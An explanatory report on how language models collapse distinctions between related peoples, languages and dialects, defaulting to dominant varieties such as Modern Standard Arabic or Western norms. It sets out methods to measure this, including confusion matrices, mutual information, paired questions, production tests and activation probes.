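# Why language models merge small peoples, languages and dialects, and how to measure it

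## What does it mean for a language model to collapse a group distinction?

A language model collapses a group distinction when its output fails to reflect a real difference between groups, or within one. Language models are computer programs that predict the next word in a text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, most of it in a small number of languages. When a question concerns a small people or a rarely written language, the answer often fits a larger related one instead. A model asked for Egyptian Arabic may write the formal Arabic of newspapers, and a model asked about a custom of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, may explain it by Western norms. Researchers call such errors homogenization, erasure or "difference unawareness", depending on their field, and collapse is the umbrella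 term for all of them.

### How a model learns, and from what

Developers build an assistant in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. The program receives some text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and then adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to make the token that came next more probable. Many repetitions yield a base model, which continues any text in the style of its training texts. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues conclude in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) that every such model represents whatever kind of language its training texts represent, even when nobody has worked out which kind that is.

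Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), train it toward answers that raters prefer (preference optimisation), and reward outputs that pass some check (reinforcement learning). In experiments on English dialects, *DiaLLM* (2026) found that pretraining and fine-tuning determined a model's benchmark scores, while preference training barely changed the scores but visibly changed the model's text. A model can therefore lose a dialect during preference training with little change in its benchmark scores.

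The training text is also very uneven. Under Zipf's law, popularised by the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, the r-th most common word has a frequency of roughly C/r, for some constant C. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American English from 1961, "the" makes up about 7% of the text and "of" about 3.5%, while roughly half of the distinct words occur only once. The many rare items form the long tail. Languages also have a long tail. *BYOL* (2026) sorts them into tiers by the number of words in FineWeb2, a multilingual collection of web text. Languages in the top tier have more than 100 billion words each, at least 20,000 times as many as those in the bottom tier, which have at most 5 million.

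Language models perform worse on less common languages. *CommonLID* (2026) had GPT-5 name the language of a text, and the model scored 91.8 out of 100 on 76 core languages but 70.3 on a set of 1,351. GlotLID, a small program that only identifies languages, scored 93.5 and 90.0. So most of these languages can be told apart in writing, and GPT-5 failed to make distinctions that a much smaller program could make.

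### What counts as a group

The groups here are peoples and the forms of language they use. Linguists call any form of language a variety, and Grieve and colleagues point out that this term lets them avoid the often political dispute over what counts as a separate language. Scots, for example, is a variety whether or not it is also a language separate from English. A dialect is a variety used by people of a certain region, class or ethnicity. A standard variety is the codified form used by schools, media and most publishers. The two can differ widely, as in Arabic, where Modern Standard Arabic dominates formal writing but people use regional dialects in everyday talk, and these dialects differ from the standard and from one another.

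Some language varieties are so similar that the same sentence can be correct in both. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is both Czech and Slovak. *CHALIS* (2026) calls such pairs language cousins, and notes that one of the two usually has less training data. ISO 639-3, the international standard that gives each language a three-letter code, also has codes for macrolanguages, which are groups of closely related languages that people treat as one for some purposes. The code *ful*, for Fulah, covers nine languages, including Adamawa Fulfulde (*fub*). *AfroScope* (2026) examined the African languages that identification programs confuse most and found that the confusion came mainly from macrolanguage overlaps and geographic proximity.

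Peoples are harder to delimit, and where one ends and another begins is often disputed. The same community can be called Hani in China and Akha in Thailand.

For languages, checkable differences come from linguistic typology, which compares languages by structure, regardless of ancestry, and studies which patterns occur and which occur together. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1963, for instance, that languages with the verb at the end of the sentence tend to place words like "in" after the noun. The field's main reference work is the World Atlas of Language Structures. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that the atlas covers 192 features and 2,660 languages, with a fixed set of possible values for each feature, but that many entries are missing. Closely related languages can differ sharply on such features. Russian nouns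 have six cases, for example, while Bulgarian, also a Slavic language, has lost nearly all of its noun cases.

### Prototypes

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people see some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Students rated a robin as an excellent example of a bird and a penguin as a poor one. The best example is the category's prototype, and people rely on it when they lack information. In 1975, Lance Rips told participants that one species on an island had a disease and asked them about the others. They generalised more readily from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins.

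The idea applies to language models by analogy. The best-documented member of a family, such as Standard German among the German dialects or Hindi compared with Urdu, takes the robin's place. The analogy predicts that models will mostly err in one direction, by giving the rarely documented group the properties of the well-documented one.

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from four companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 items, and in those answers they credited a script with a feature it lacks 3.9 times as often as they denied it a feature it has. Much of the effect came from one question, whether people use the script for religion; without it, the ratio drops to 1.77. Models would make these errors if they filled gaps from a generic idea of a script, but also if they merely leaned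 toward answering "yes". The counts don't show which script a borrowed feature came from.

### Collapse, merging and flattening

A language model collapses a distinction between two groups when its answers about them differ by less than the facts do, or not at all. The groups might differ in word order, funeral rites or the spread of opinion on taxes. The test is to ask the model the same question about each group, changing only the group's name.

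A model collapses a group distinction only if the groups really differ, because identical answers about groups that do not differ are correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built this condition into their tests in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Each of their eight question sets pairs 1,000 questions in which the groups call for different answers with 1,000 in which they do not. One of their motivating examples is a reply from Claude that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 favoured models that treat every group alike, so a model that collapsed every distinction would do well on those benchmarks.

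A subtler case is a model that shifts its answers too little between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) had models answer in the role of members of different demographic groups, and the models often gave very similar answers for groups that disagree substantially in human data.

That result is an example of merging, or collapse between groups, in which the model treats group B as if it were group A. The study calls this "flattening", but this report uses that word for collapse within a group, in which the model portrays members as more alike than they are. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 1,144 invented people on 26 dimensions, including age, country and hobbies, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. One model, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers.

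A model can flatten groups without merging them. In the same experiment, Qwen3-32B kept two groups far apart but erased nearly all the variety inside them. It separated people with a high level of a trait from people with a low level by 13.7 standard deviations on average, in a field where 2 already counts as huge. Answers ran from 1 to 5, so the two group averages could differ by at most 4 points, which means the standard deviation inside the groups was about 0.3 of a point or less.

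### Where merging appears

A model can merge two groups when it identifies them, by naming B as A. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) prompted base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to identify a writer's native language from a title and an abstract. The models often output American or British English regardless of the input, and almost never correctly identified writers whose first language was French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

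A model collapses a distinction in attribution when it names group B correctly but gives it the properties of group A. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with questions from Igbo community sources. GPT-4o mini answered 93.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when it had to explain the customs in its own words, it sometimes substituted Western norms. One of the proverbs in the test affirms that people share resources first through the extended family and then through the nuclear family. The wrong option designed to catch models that default to Western norms says that everyone receives an equal individual portion.

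Finally, a model can collapse a distinction when it writes, producing A when someone asks for B. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, asked models to translate English sentences into Egyptian Arabic and rated 100 translations from each of four systems by hand, once for meaning and once for dialect. EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 out of 100 for meaning and 36.4 for dialect. Jais-2-70B, which was trained on far more dialect text, scored 94.6 and 98.5 on the same sentences, so the task was feasible.

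### What collapse is not

A model that merges two groups can be hard to tell from one that simply lacks knowledge of one of them. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), models correctly defined words from the dialect of the German city of Mainz 4.24% of the time, against 86.89% for English words. This shows merging only if the wrong definitions are correct for similar words in Standard German. In general, a wrong answer about group B is a sign of merging when it would have been correct about group A. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) dropped the fact-based half of Wang and colleagues' benchmark for a related reason. A model may fail that half because it lacks the fact, and the score doesn't separate this from a failure to distinguish groups. Ignorance and merging often occur together, since a model that lacks a fact about B may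 use what it knows about A instead.

A negative stereotype usually exaggerates the difference between groups instead of erasing it. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) found that models writing debate arguments about terrorism put Arabs in the stereotyped role more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, where an even split among the groups would give 20%. Such a model distinguishes Arabs from other groups too readily, but it may still ignore differences among Arabs. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) classifies stereotyping under homogeneity because it reduces a whole population to a few roles.

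Unlike collapse, hallucination, or random invention, has no direction. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes a speech system that mistook Northern Frisian for Dutch and Urdu for Hindi, which are merging errors toward a bigger relative. The system also mistook Greek for Highland Puebla Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, which no theory of prototypes would predict. Separating the two kinds of error matters when deciding how much to blame on collapse. Uzor and colleagues used separate labels for hallucination, Western default, pan-African generalisation and the substitution of another ethnic group's practice, and hallucination was the main label for 93% of the open answers to English questions. The figure is rough because there was only one annotator, but for Igbo culture, invention seems to have been a much bigger problem than borrowing.

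### Stored, retrieved, expressed

A language model may collapse a distinction because its parameters don't store it, because it can't retrieve the stored distinction even when someone asks directly, or because it can retrieve the distinction but doesn't make it when writing.

Language models often store facts that they cannot readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions that varied the wording and the direction of asking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning before the answer. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often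 differed by more than 25 percentage points. However, all of these facts came from Wikipedia. A ritual that nobody has written about online may be missing from the model's parameters altogether, in which case a better prompt will not retrieve it.

A model's default output is what it produces when the prompt names no group, and its requested output is what it produces when the prompt names one. A distinction can be present in one and absent from the other. It can also appear in answers to one kind of question but not another. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. A model answered yes when asked whether the Hani of China and the Akha of Thailand share a culture, but when asked separately to describe that culture, it wrote that there was no connection across the border. This is flattening, which reduces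 a people spread over several states to its members in one. The study scored 396 narratives from 4 to 12 for how well they conveyed the cross-border side of a people's identity. The average was 8.50 where the model had answered the matching factual question correctly and 8.35 where it had not, a difference well within chance.

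## Which tests show that a model has merged two groups?

No single test can show whether a model stores a distinction, retrieves it and uses it in its output, because each kind of test examines a different step. Researchers can show a model some text and ask which group it comes from. They can ask the same question about two groups, or ask for text in a particular variety and compare it with what the model writes by default. They can also compare the model's answers to a yes-or-no question and an open question about the same fact. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text). Only the probe needs access to the model's internals, so anyone can run the other tests on a commercial assistant.

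### Identifying a group from its language

In an identification test, a researcher gives the model texts from known groups and asks it to name each text's group. The researcher records the counts in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true group and one column for each answer. For example, the researcher might show the model 100 texts in each of four varieties of a hypothetical language, where A is the standard variety and B, C and D are regional ones.

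| True variety | Answer "A" | Answer "B" | Answer "C" | Answer "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The model gets 200 of the 400 texts right (50%), twice as many as it would by always answering "A", the standard variety. But 170 of its 200 wrong answers are also "A", so it takes most unfamiliar texts for the standard variety. If it had guessed whenever it was unsure, it would often have answered B, C and D too.

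Average accuracy also depends on how often each variety comes up. If 97% of real use is in A and 1% in each of the others, accuracy becomes 0.97 × 96% + 0.01 × (36% + 18% + 50%) = 94.2%. A program that always answered "A" would score higher, at 97%. A developer who saw only the 94.2% would not notice that the model misses most texts in B and C and half of those in D.

Real models produce matrices much like this one. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models identify nine national varieties of English in conversations. The researchers generated each conversation in American English, then rewrote it in the other eight varieties using rules checked by linguists who speak them. The content stayed the same while words, spelling and grammar changed. The best models averaged about 70% accuracy, but none reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled 33%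 of the Canadian conversations correctly and 31% as American. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 15% and 69%.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers, since a short text is often valid in several varieties. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for Arabic dialects, cites a finding that 66% of one dialect classifier's apparent mistakes were not mistakes. To allow for this, Oh and colleagues recorded every change they made to a conversation and accepted any variety in which all the changes were valid. Even so, ambiguity helped small models, which did better on short conversations than on long ones because a habitual answer of "American" or "British" is more often acceptable when there are few clues. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored below a rule that always answers "British".

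An identification test shows whether a model can match a way of writing to the name of a language or dialect. A model may fail the test and still understand the variety well. It may also pass by noticing a few spellings while knowing nothing else about the people who use them.

### Scoring the matrix

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so researchers need other scores to see merging. Write n(B, A) for the number of B texts that the model labels A, and n(B) for the number of B texts. The asymmetric confusion between B and A is

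n(B, A) / n(B) − n(A, B) / n(A).

For B this is 60/100 − 2/100, or 58 percentage points. For C it is 69 points and for D 39. Two varieties that merely resemble each other would produce errors in both directions and a score near zero. A high score means that the model mistakes one variety for the other but rarely the reverse, as the idea of a prototype predicts.

The coarse-fine gap is accuracy on the broad category minus accuracy on the specific group within it. If the possible answers had also included other languages and the model had never chosen one, its accuracy on the language would be 100%, and the gap would be 100 − 36 = 64 points for B, 82 for C and 4 for A. Robinson and colleagues compute such a pair of scores for Arabic, one for the country whose dialect a model should write and one for the surrounding region. A large gap means that the model can place a text roughly. If accuracy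 on the broad category is also low, the model probably cannot do even that.

For a group B, recall is the share of B texts that the model labels B, and precision is the share of texts labelled B that are B. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones. In the example, recall for A is 96%, but precision is 36%, because only 96 of the 266 texts that the model labels A are A. The four F1 values are 0.52, 0.47, 0.28 and 0.65, and macro F1 is 0.48. A model that always answered "A" would score 0.10.

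Macro F1 falls when the model overuses "A", but it barely distinguishes merging from random error. If the model got the same number of texts right in each row and spread its errors evenly over the other three columns, macro F1 would be 0.47.

Mutual information does depend on where the errors go. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) explains it through a message: it is the amount of information a sender saves when passing on the true labels, if the receiver already has the model's labels. The formula is

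I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where x is the true variety, y is the model's answer, p is the share of texts in each cell, row or column of the matrix, and the sum runs over all cells. With four equally common varieties, a perfect model scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Mutual information can also be computed from entropy, the average uncertainty of an outcome in bits. The model answers "A" 66.5% of the time, "B" 13.25%, "C" 6.75% and "D" 13.5%, which gives an entropy of 1.43 bits. The entropies within the rows for A, B, C and D are 0.30, 1.19, 1.25 and 1.46 bits, which average 1.05. Mutual information is the difference between 1.43 and 1.05, about 0.38 bits.

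Raising 2 to the power of the mutual information, here 0.38 bits, gives the effective number of groups, 2^0.38 ≈ 1.3. The model's answers carry as much information as if it could tell 1.3 equally common groups apart. A perfect model would score 4, and one that always answers "A" would score 1. A model that always recognises D and labels everything else A would also have 50% accuracy, but its mutual information would be 0.81 bits and its effective number of groups 1.75.

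The effective number of groups resembles what Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, calls the species approach to measuring diversity. That approach divides a community into subgroups and measures how evenly its members are spread across them. Rios-Sialer objects that it treats all members of a subgroup as equally rare. The effective number of groups has the same limitation, so it can show that a model merges groups but not that it reduces the differences within one.

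Mutual information also has some traps:

- It ignores names. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* (2011) treats errors that disappear when two labels change places as a special case. If a model labelled every B text C and every C text B, it would be wrong about both and still score the full 2 bits. This model separates the groups and has merely attached the wrong names.
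- Small samples inflate it. With 400 texts and a four-by-four table, answers that had nothing to do with the texts would still score about 0.016 bits on average, and with 100 texts about 0.065. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), which compared 47 classes of images with clusters that an algorithm found, corrected its estimates for this.
- It is a lower bound. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) notes that a figure from a confusion matrix may vastly underestimate the information present. The 0.38 bits therefore measure what the model's answers reveal, and the model may store more.

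### How many texts a test needs

A score from 100 texts is an estimate, and another 100 texts would give a slightly different one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a proportion p from n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval as p ± 1.96 standard errors. For B, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64/100) = 0.048, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is 36% plus or minus 9 points. Here n is 100 rather than the 400 texts in the whole test, because only the B texts measure accuracy on B.

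This formula is too optimistic for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst near 0% and 100%, where many cells of a confusion matrix lie. For example, if the model labels one A text in 100 as C, the formula puts the true rate between −1% and 3%. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples and here gives 0.2% to 5.4%.

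Smaller effects take more texts to detect. The asymmetric confusion between A and B is 58 points, plus or minus 10, so 100 texts per variety are enough to show that the model merged them. Between B and C, the model makes the error 10 times in one direction and 3 times in the other. That difference of 7 points, plus or minus 7, may be chance.

By the standard-error formula, measuring B's accuracy takes about 350 texts for a margin of 5 points and about 980 for a margin of 3. In a test of Llama 3.1, *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) found that accuracy for each language settled between 250 and 500 samples. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. A reasonable rule is 100 texts per group to find strong merging, 250 to 500 to compare groups, and about 1,000 to check whether a new model has improved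 slightly. There may not be 1,000 texts in a variety that people rarely write.

These numbers hold only if the texts are independent. If ten authors wrote the 100 texts in B, some authors may be easier for the model than others, and the test then has fewer than 100 independent observations. Using 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error was 1.9 times as large when it allowed for the grouping. Grouping can also help if the researcher compares answers pair by pair. When the same 100 sentences are translated into two varieties, the hard sentences tend to be hard in both, so subtracting one result from the other for each sentence removes much of the noise.

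### Asking the same question about two groups

To test what information a model gives about two groups, a researcher asks the same question about A and B, changing only the name. The question might be about word order, who inherits a house, or how people greet an elder. The researcher can check answers about grammar against the World Atlas of Language Structures, and answers about customs against community sources or ethnographies. Identification tests don't measure whether a model gives the right information about a group.

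On questions where the correct answers for A and B differ, a model's answer about B can be right, wrong but right for A, or wrong for both. The useful score is the borrowing rate, the share of wrong answers about B that would be right for A. If a question has k possible answers and a model guessed evenly among the wrong ones, it would give A's answer 1/(k − 1) of the time, or about 17% with seven possible answers. A rate far above that suggests merging. However, A's answer may also be the most common one in the world, so a model that always gave the most common answer would seem to borrow from A. Including questions where A's answer is unusual solves this.

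Another design names both groups in one question. In a legal example from Wang and colleagues, a clothing shop bans headwear for its staff, and the model must say whether the shop might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice within reason, so the answer is the cap. The score, which they call difference awareness, is

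correct group / (correct group + wrong group + "no difference"),

counted over questions where the groups do differ. Guessing gives one third. A companion measure uses questions where the groups do not differ, and penalises a model that distinguishes them anyway. Without it, a model could score perfectly by finding differences everywhere.

A score below one third is also informative, because guessing would do better. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 17.2% on questions about which of two assumptions is more harmful. The formula combines two kinds of answer, choosing the wrong group and denying a difference. Only the second is merging, so a test for merging should report them separately. These questions also ask for a value judgement, so a model that answers "both equally harmful" may be expressing a view about stereotypes rather than failing to tell two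 groups apart.

Some questions have numerical answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5. For these, researchers can compare the variance between groups with the variance within them:

R = V(between) / V(within).

V(between) is the variance of the group averages, and V(within) is the variance of individual answers inside a group, averaged over the groups. Suppose real speakers of A, B, C and D give average answers of 2.0, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.8 to a question, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Then V(between) is 0.45, V(within) is 1 and their ratio, R, is 0.45. A model that merges the groups pushes the averages together, which lowers R. A model that flattens each group shrinks the spread inside it, which raises R. For example, if the averages are right but the standard deviation is 0.3, R is 5. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-32B's personality answers. A model that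 does both can still have the right ratio, because cutting both variances to a tenth leaves R at 0.45. Researchers should therefore report the two variances as well as the ratio, next to the same figures for real people.

Correct averages can also hide errors about individuals. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had models predict how 1,392 South Koreans had rated true and false claims about COVID-19. One prompting method gave the false claims an average rating of 2.01 out of 4, close to the real 2.04. But its predictions of how well each person told true claims from false ones correlated at only 0.31 with the real scores.

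### Requested and default output

In a production test, evaluators ask the model to write in B and check which variety it wrote. They should also rate the text for meaning, because a model can convey a sentence accurately in the wrong variety, as Jon, Bondok and Bojar's ratings of Egyptian Arabic translations showed.

The researcher then repeats the test without naming B. The prompt should still give the model some reason to use B, since writing the standard variety for a user who has shown no preference is not an error. Robinson and colleagues write the prompt itself in the dialect and compare the results with those for English prompts that name it. The difference between the share of outputs in B on request and the share by default measures how often the model can write B but doesn't. If the model from the worked example wrote acceptable B in 45 of 100 replies on request, and in 3 of 100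 when users wrote to it in B, the gap would be 42 percentage points.

A person or a program has to judge which variety a reply is written in. Robinson and colleagues use two automatic classifiers, one for how far a text departs from Modern Standard Arabic and one for which country's dialect it resembles, and multiply the two probabilities. If a reply is dialectal with probability 0.9 and Egyptian with probability 0.4, it scores 0.36. Almost all the models scored below 0.5 even when the prompt was in the dialect. Multiplying assumes that the two judgements are independent, and any bias in the classifiers carries over into the score. Using another language model as the judge is risky, since it may have merged the same varieties. Oh and colleagues considered such judges too unreliable for English dialects and had models pick the best reply from a list instead. This is easy to score, but a model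 that recognises a suitable reply may still not write one.

A test that simply rewarded the most dialectal text would favour caricature, because an assistant's goal is not always to copy a dialect in full. Oh and colleagues asked linguists which grammatical features an assistant should use in its replies. For some varieties, the linguists rejected up to 90% of the features in the standard database of English dialects, even though users may well use those features themselves. When other native speakers compared pairs of replies, they preferred the one with fewer dialect features 81% of the time.

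### Closed questions and open answers

A closed question has a short answer that researchers can check, such as yes or no, while an open question doesn't specify which facts to include. Asking both about the same fact can reveal distinctions that a model gets right when asked directly but otherwise leaves out. Researchers ask them in separate conversations so that the closed question doesn't influence the open answer.

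A researcher might ask the model whether speakers of B celebrate the harvest differently from speakers of A, and separately ask it to describe harvest customs in the country. The score is the share of facts that the model gets right when asked the closed question but omits from the open answer. The researcher has to compare this score between the two groups, because any short description leaves most things out. If the model omits 70% of B's customs and 65% of A's, its descriptions are just brief, but if it omits 70% of B's and only 20% of A's, that would be collapse.

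A model can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and one that leans toward "yes" does well on true statements. The correct answer should therefore be "no" for half of the questions. Answers can also change from one run to the next. In their study of border peoples, Sun and colleagues asked each closed question three times and got the same answer every time in 83.6% of cases.

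If the model fails the closed question, it may lack the fact or just be unable to retrieve it. The easiest of several follow-up tests for separating these cases is to offer a list of answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist subject, the share of trivia questions that a model answered correctly in its own words fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The model seems to have lost its ability to produce answers more than the knowledge behind them, though the comparison is weakened because the two formats used different questions. Calderon and colleagues used the same facts in both formats and found that reversing a question made it harder to answer freely but no harder to answer from a list of options.

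A model can pick the right answer from a list by ruling out the others. The start of the answer is a weaker hint. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token and lets the model finish, so a model trying to name Bulgarian might get only "Bul". Because this cue also narrows the possibilities, the paper compares it with wrong beginnings that are of the same kind and equally likely. The test requires a model that lets users write the start of its reply.

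Calderon and colleagues test whether a model stores a fact by giving it the strongest cue, the passage in which the fact originally appeared. They ask for eight answers to each question and count the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are right. When allowed to reason before answering, models could answer 40–65% of the questions about facts that they stored but could not recall directly, against 5–20% for facts that they did not store. Success after reasoning is therefore good evidence of storage, although models sometimes succeed by inference.

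Showing that a model does not store a distinction is much harder, because a better prompt might always bring it out. The dialect of Mainz is a plausible case of a distinction that models don't store. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* tested whether models could define dialect words and produce the words from their definitions. Adding examples or automatically extracted rules to the prompt improved results only modestly. But the study tried only those two prompting techniques and did not include a multiple-choice test, which could have detected knowledge the models failed to retrieve.

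### Probing the activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for texts from known groups, train a simple classifier on some of them to predict the group, and test it on the rest. If the classifier beats chance, the activations contain information about the group, whether or not the model uses it.

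Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, applied this to 25 city dialects of Arabic and the standard variety. They used translations of the same travel sentences, so the probe could not identify a dialect by its topic. It identified the variety more often than the 1 in 26 expected by chance, so the models keep some of the distinctions. The strongest overlap is between neighbouring cities such as Rabat and Fes. When the researchers grouped the activations without using the labels, the groups matched the dialects only weakly. Normalised mutual information, which measures this match on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM.

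Overlap is still not the same as merging into the standard variety, and Sallouh and colleagues tested for that separately. For each token x, they computed the ratio

Λ = p(own dialect | x) / p(other variety | x).

A ratio below 1 means that the activation looks more like the other variety than its own. If the models converted dialects into Modern Standard Arabic internally, the low ratios would cluster around it. About 30% of the comparisons fell below 1, but they did not cluster around any single variety. This is like measuring asymmetric confusion from activations instead of output, and it points to a different conclusion from the output. The models' representations of the dialects overlap without all matching Modern Standard Arabic, so a model that usually answers in the standard variety does not necessarily represent every dialect as the standard.

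Probes may pick up a few writers' habits rather than features of the dialect, and the Arabic collection has relatively few writers per dialect. Running the same kind of classifier on the raw text shows how much of the result comes from spelling alone. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes that two ways of determining which language a model is working in can give different answers for the same prompt and layer. One compares the layer's activation with typical activations for each language, and the other passes it through the model's final output step to see which words come out. Even if a probe recognises the dialect of a text, that doesn't show whether the model knows the customs of the people who speak it.

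### A minimum protocol

A test for merging needs several closely related groups. The dominant one must be among them, because otherwise the model has no chance to mistake a smaller group for it. Each group also needs its own label. The speech benchmark *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts Standard, Beijing and Northeastern Mandarin under one label, because it has few recordings of the last two and speakers understand one another. A model could therefore merge these three without losing points. Native speakers should mark every variety in which a text is correct and confirm the facts on which the groups differ.

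The researcher then runs all three output tests (identification, paired questions and production) on every group, testing production both on request and by default. If the paired questions show that the model knows a distinction, the researcher asks an open question about the same fact to see whether the model makes that distinction in free writing. Identification takes 1,000 texts for four varieties, at 250 texts each.

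The results should include the full confusion matrix, because anyone can compute the other scores from it, and an interval for each group. They should also compare the model's scores with those from always answering "A" (the majority-class baseline), from random guessing, and from native speakers or a specialised language identifier, which show what is possible. If speakers cannot tell B from A in these texts, the model's failure to do so is not a fault in the model.

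The pattern of results for a group then suggests a diagnosis:

| Results for group B | Likely diagnosis | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails closed questions, lists and cues, and cannot write B on request. A probe does no better than chance. | Not stored | Success with the original passage or after reasoning |
| It fails closed questions, but finds the answer with a list, a cue or time to reason. | Stored, not retrieved | Equal success on invented facts about B, which would mean it is guessing well |
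| It answers closed questions and writes B on request, but replies in A by default or leaves B out of open answers. | Retrieved, not expressed | Equally frequent omission of facts about A |
| A probe beats chance, but every output test fails. | Undecided | Equal accuracy from a classifier that sees only the spelling |
| Accuracy is low, but mutual information is high. | Wrong names, not merging | Errors on paired questions that match A's answers |

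The same model can need different diagnoses for different groups, and for different facts about one group. The worked example, in which the model labels 60 of 100 B texts as A, fits several rows of the table. If the model also writes good B on request, it must store much of what separates B from A, and its problem is connecting B's texts with B's name. If it picks A's words from every list and produces A whatever the prompt, it probably never learned B. Calderon and colleagues argue for changing pretraining when facts are missing, for example by using more data or a larger model, and for changing post-training when the model stores facts but cannot recall them.

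## What can make such a test misleading?

A test that follows this protocol can still report merging where there is none, or miss merging that is there. The cause is usually the labels, the grading program, or what the researchers compare the answers with.

### Sentences that are correct in two varieties

Most dialect test sets give each text a single label, even though the same text can be correct in several dialects. In *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) blame this practice for much of the poor performance of programs that identify Arabic dialects. In one collection of translated sentences, "Where is the station?" has the same translation in the dialects of 12 countries. Keleg and Magdy trained a classifier on tweets from 18 countries, and it labelled 51% of a test set correctly. They then showed native speakers of seven dialects the tweets that the classifier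 had wrongly assigned to their dialect. The speakers accepted 325 of the 490 tweets (66%) as correct in their dialect. Counting those answers as right raised macro F1 from 0.56 to 0.72.

Single labels also put a ceiling on accuracy. If a share P₂ of the texts is valid in two dialects, P₃ in three and so on, even an excellent classifier has to guess which valid dialect the label names, so its expected accuracy is at most

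P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …

If 40% of texts are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the ceiling on accuracy is 80%. A model could beat that only by learning which dialect the labels favour, so the test would reward merging the dialects.

Texts that are correct in both varieties can greatly inflate a measure of merging. In the worked example, the model labelled 60 of 100 B texts as A. If 40 of those were also correct A, only 20 would be errors, and the asymmetric confusion between B and A would drop from 58 points to 18.

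Multi-label scoring removes the problem. Speakers of each dialect say whether a sentence is valid in theirs, the model answers the same yes-or-no question for every dialect, and the researcher computes precision and recall for each one. A model that answers only "A" for a sentence valid in both A and B loses recall on B but no precision on A. Speakers should judge only their own dialect, because they rarely know which other countries would accept a sentence and tend to claim shared sentences as their own. It is also better to use more than one speaker per dialect, since they can disagree. Keleg and Magdy cite an Arabic collection in which two native speakers of the same dialect reached an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

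Older single-label test sets are hard to convert to multiple labels. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) examines data from NADI, a shared task on Arabic dialects that used single labels until 2023 and introduced multiple labels in 2024. Labeling a tweet "Sudan" doesn't show that Egyptians would reject it as their dialect, so the old data don't reliably show which dialects a tweet doesn't belong to.

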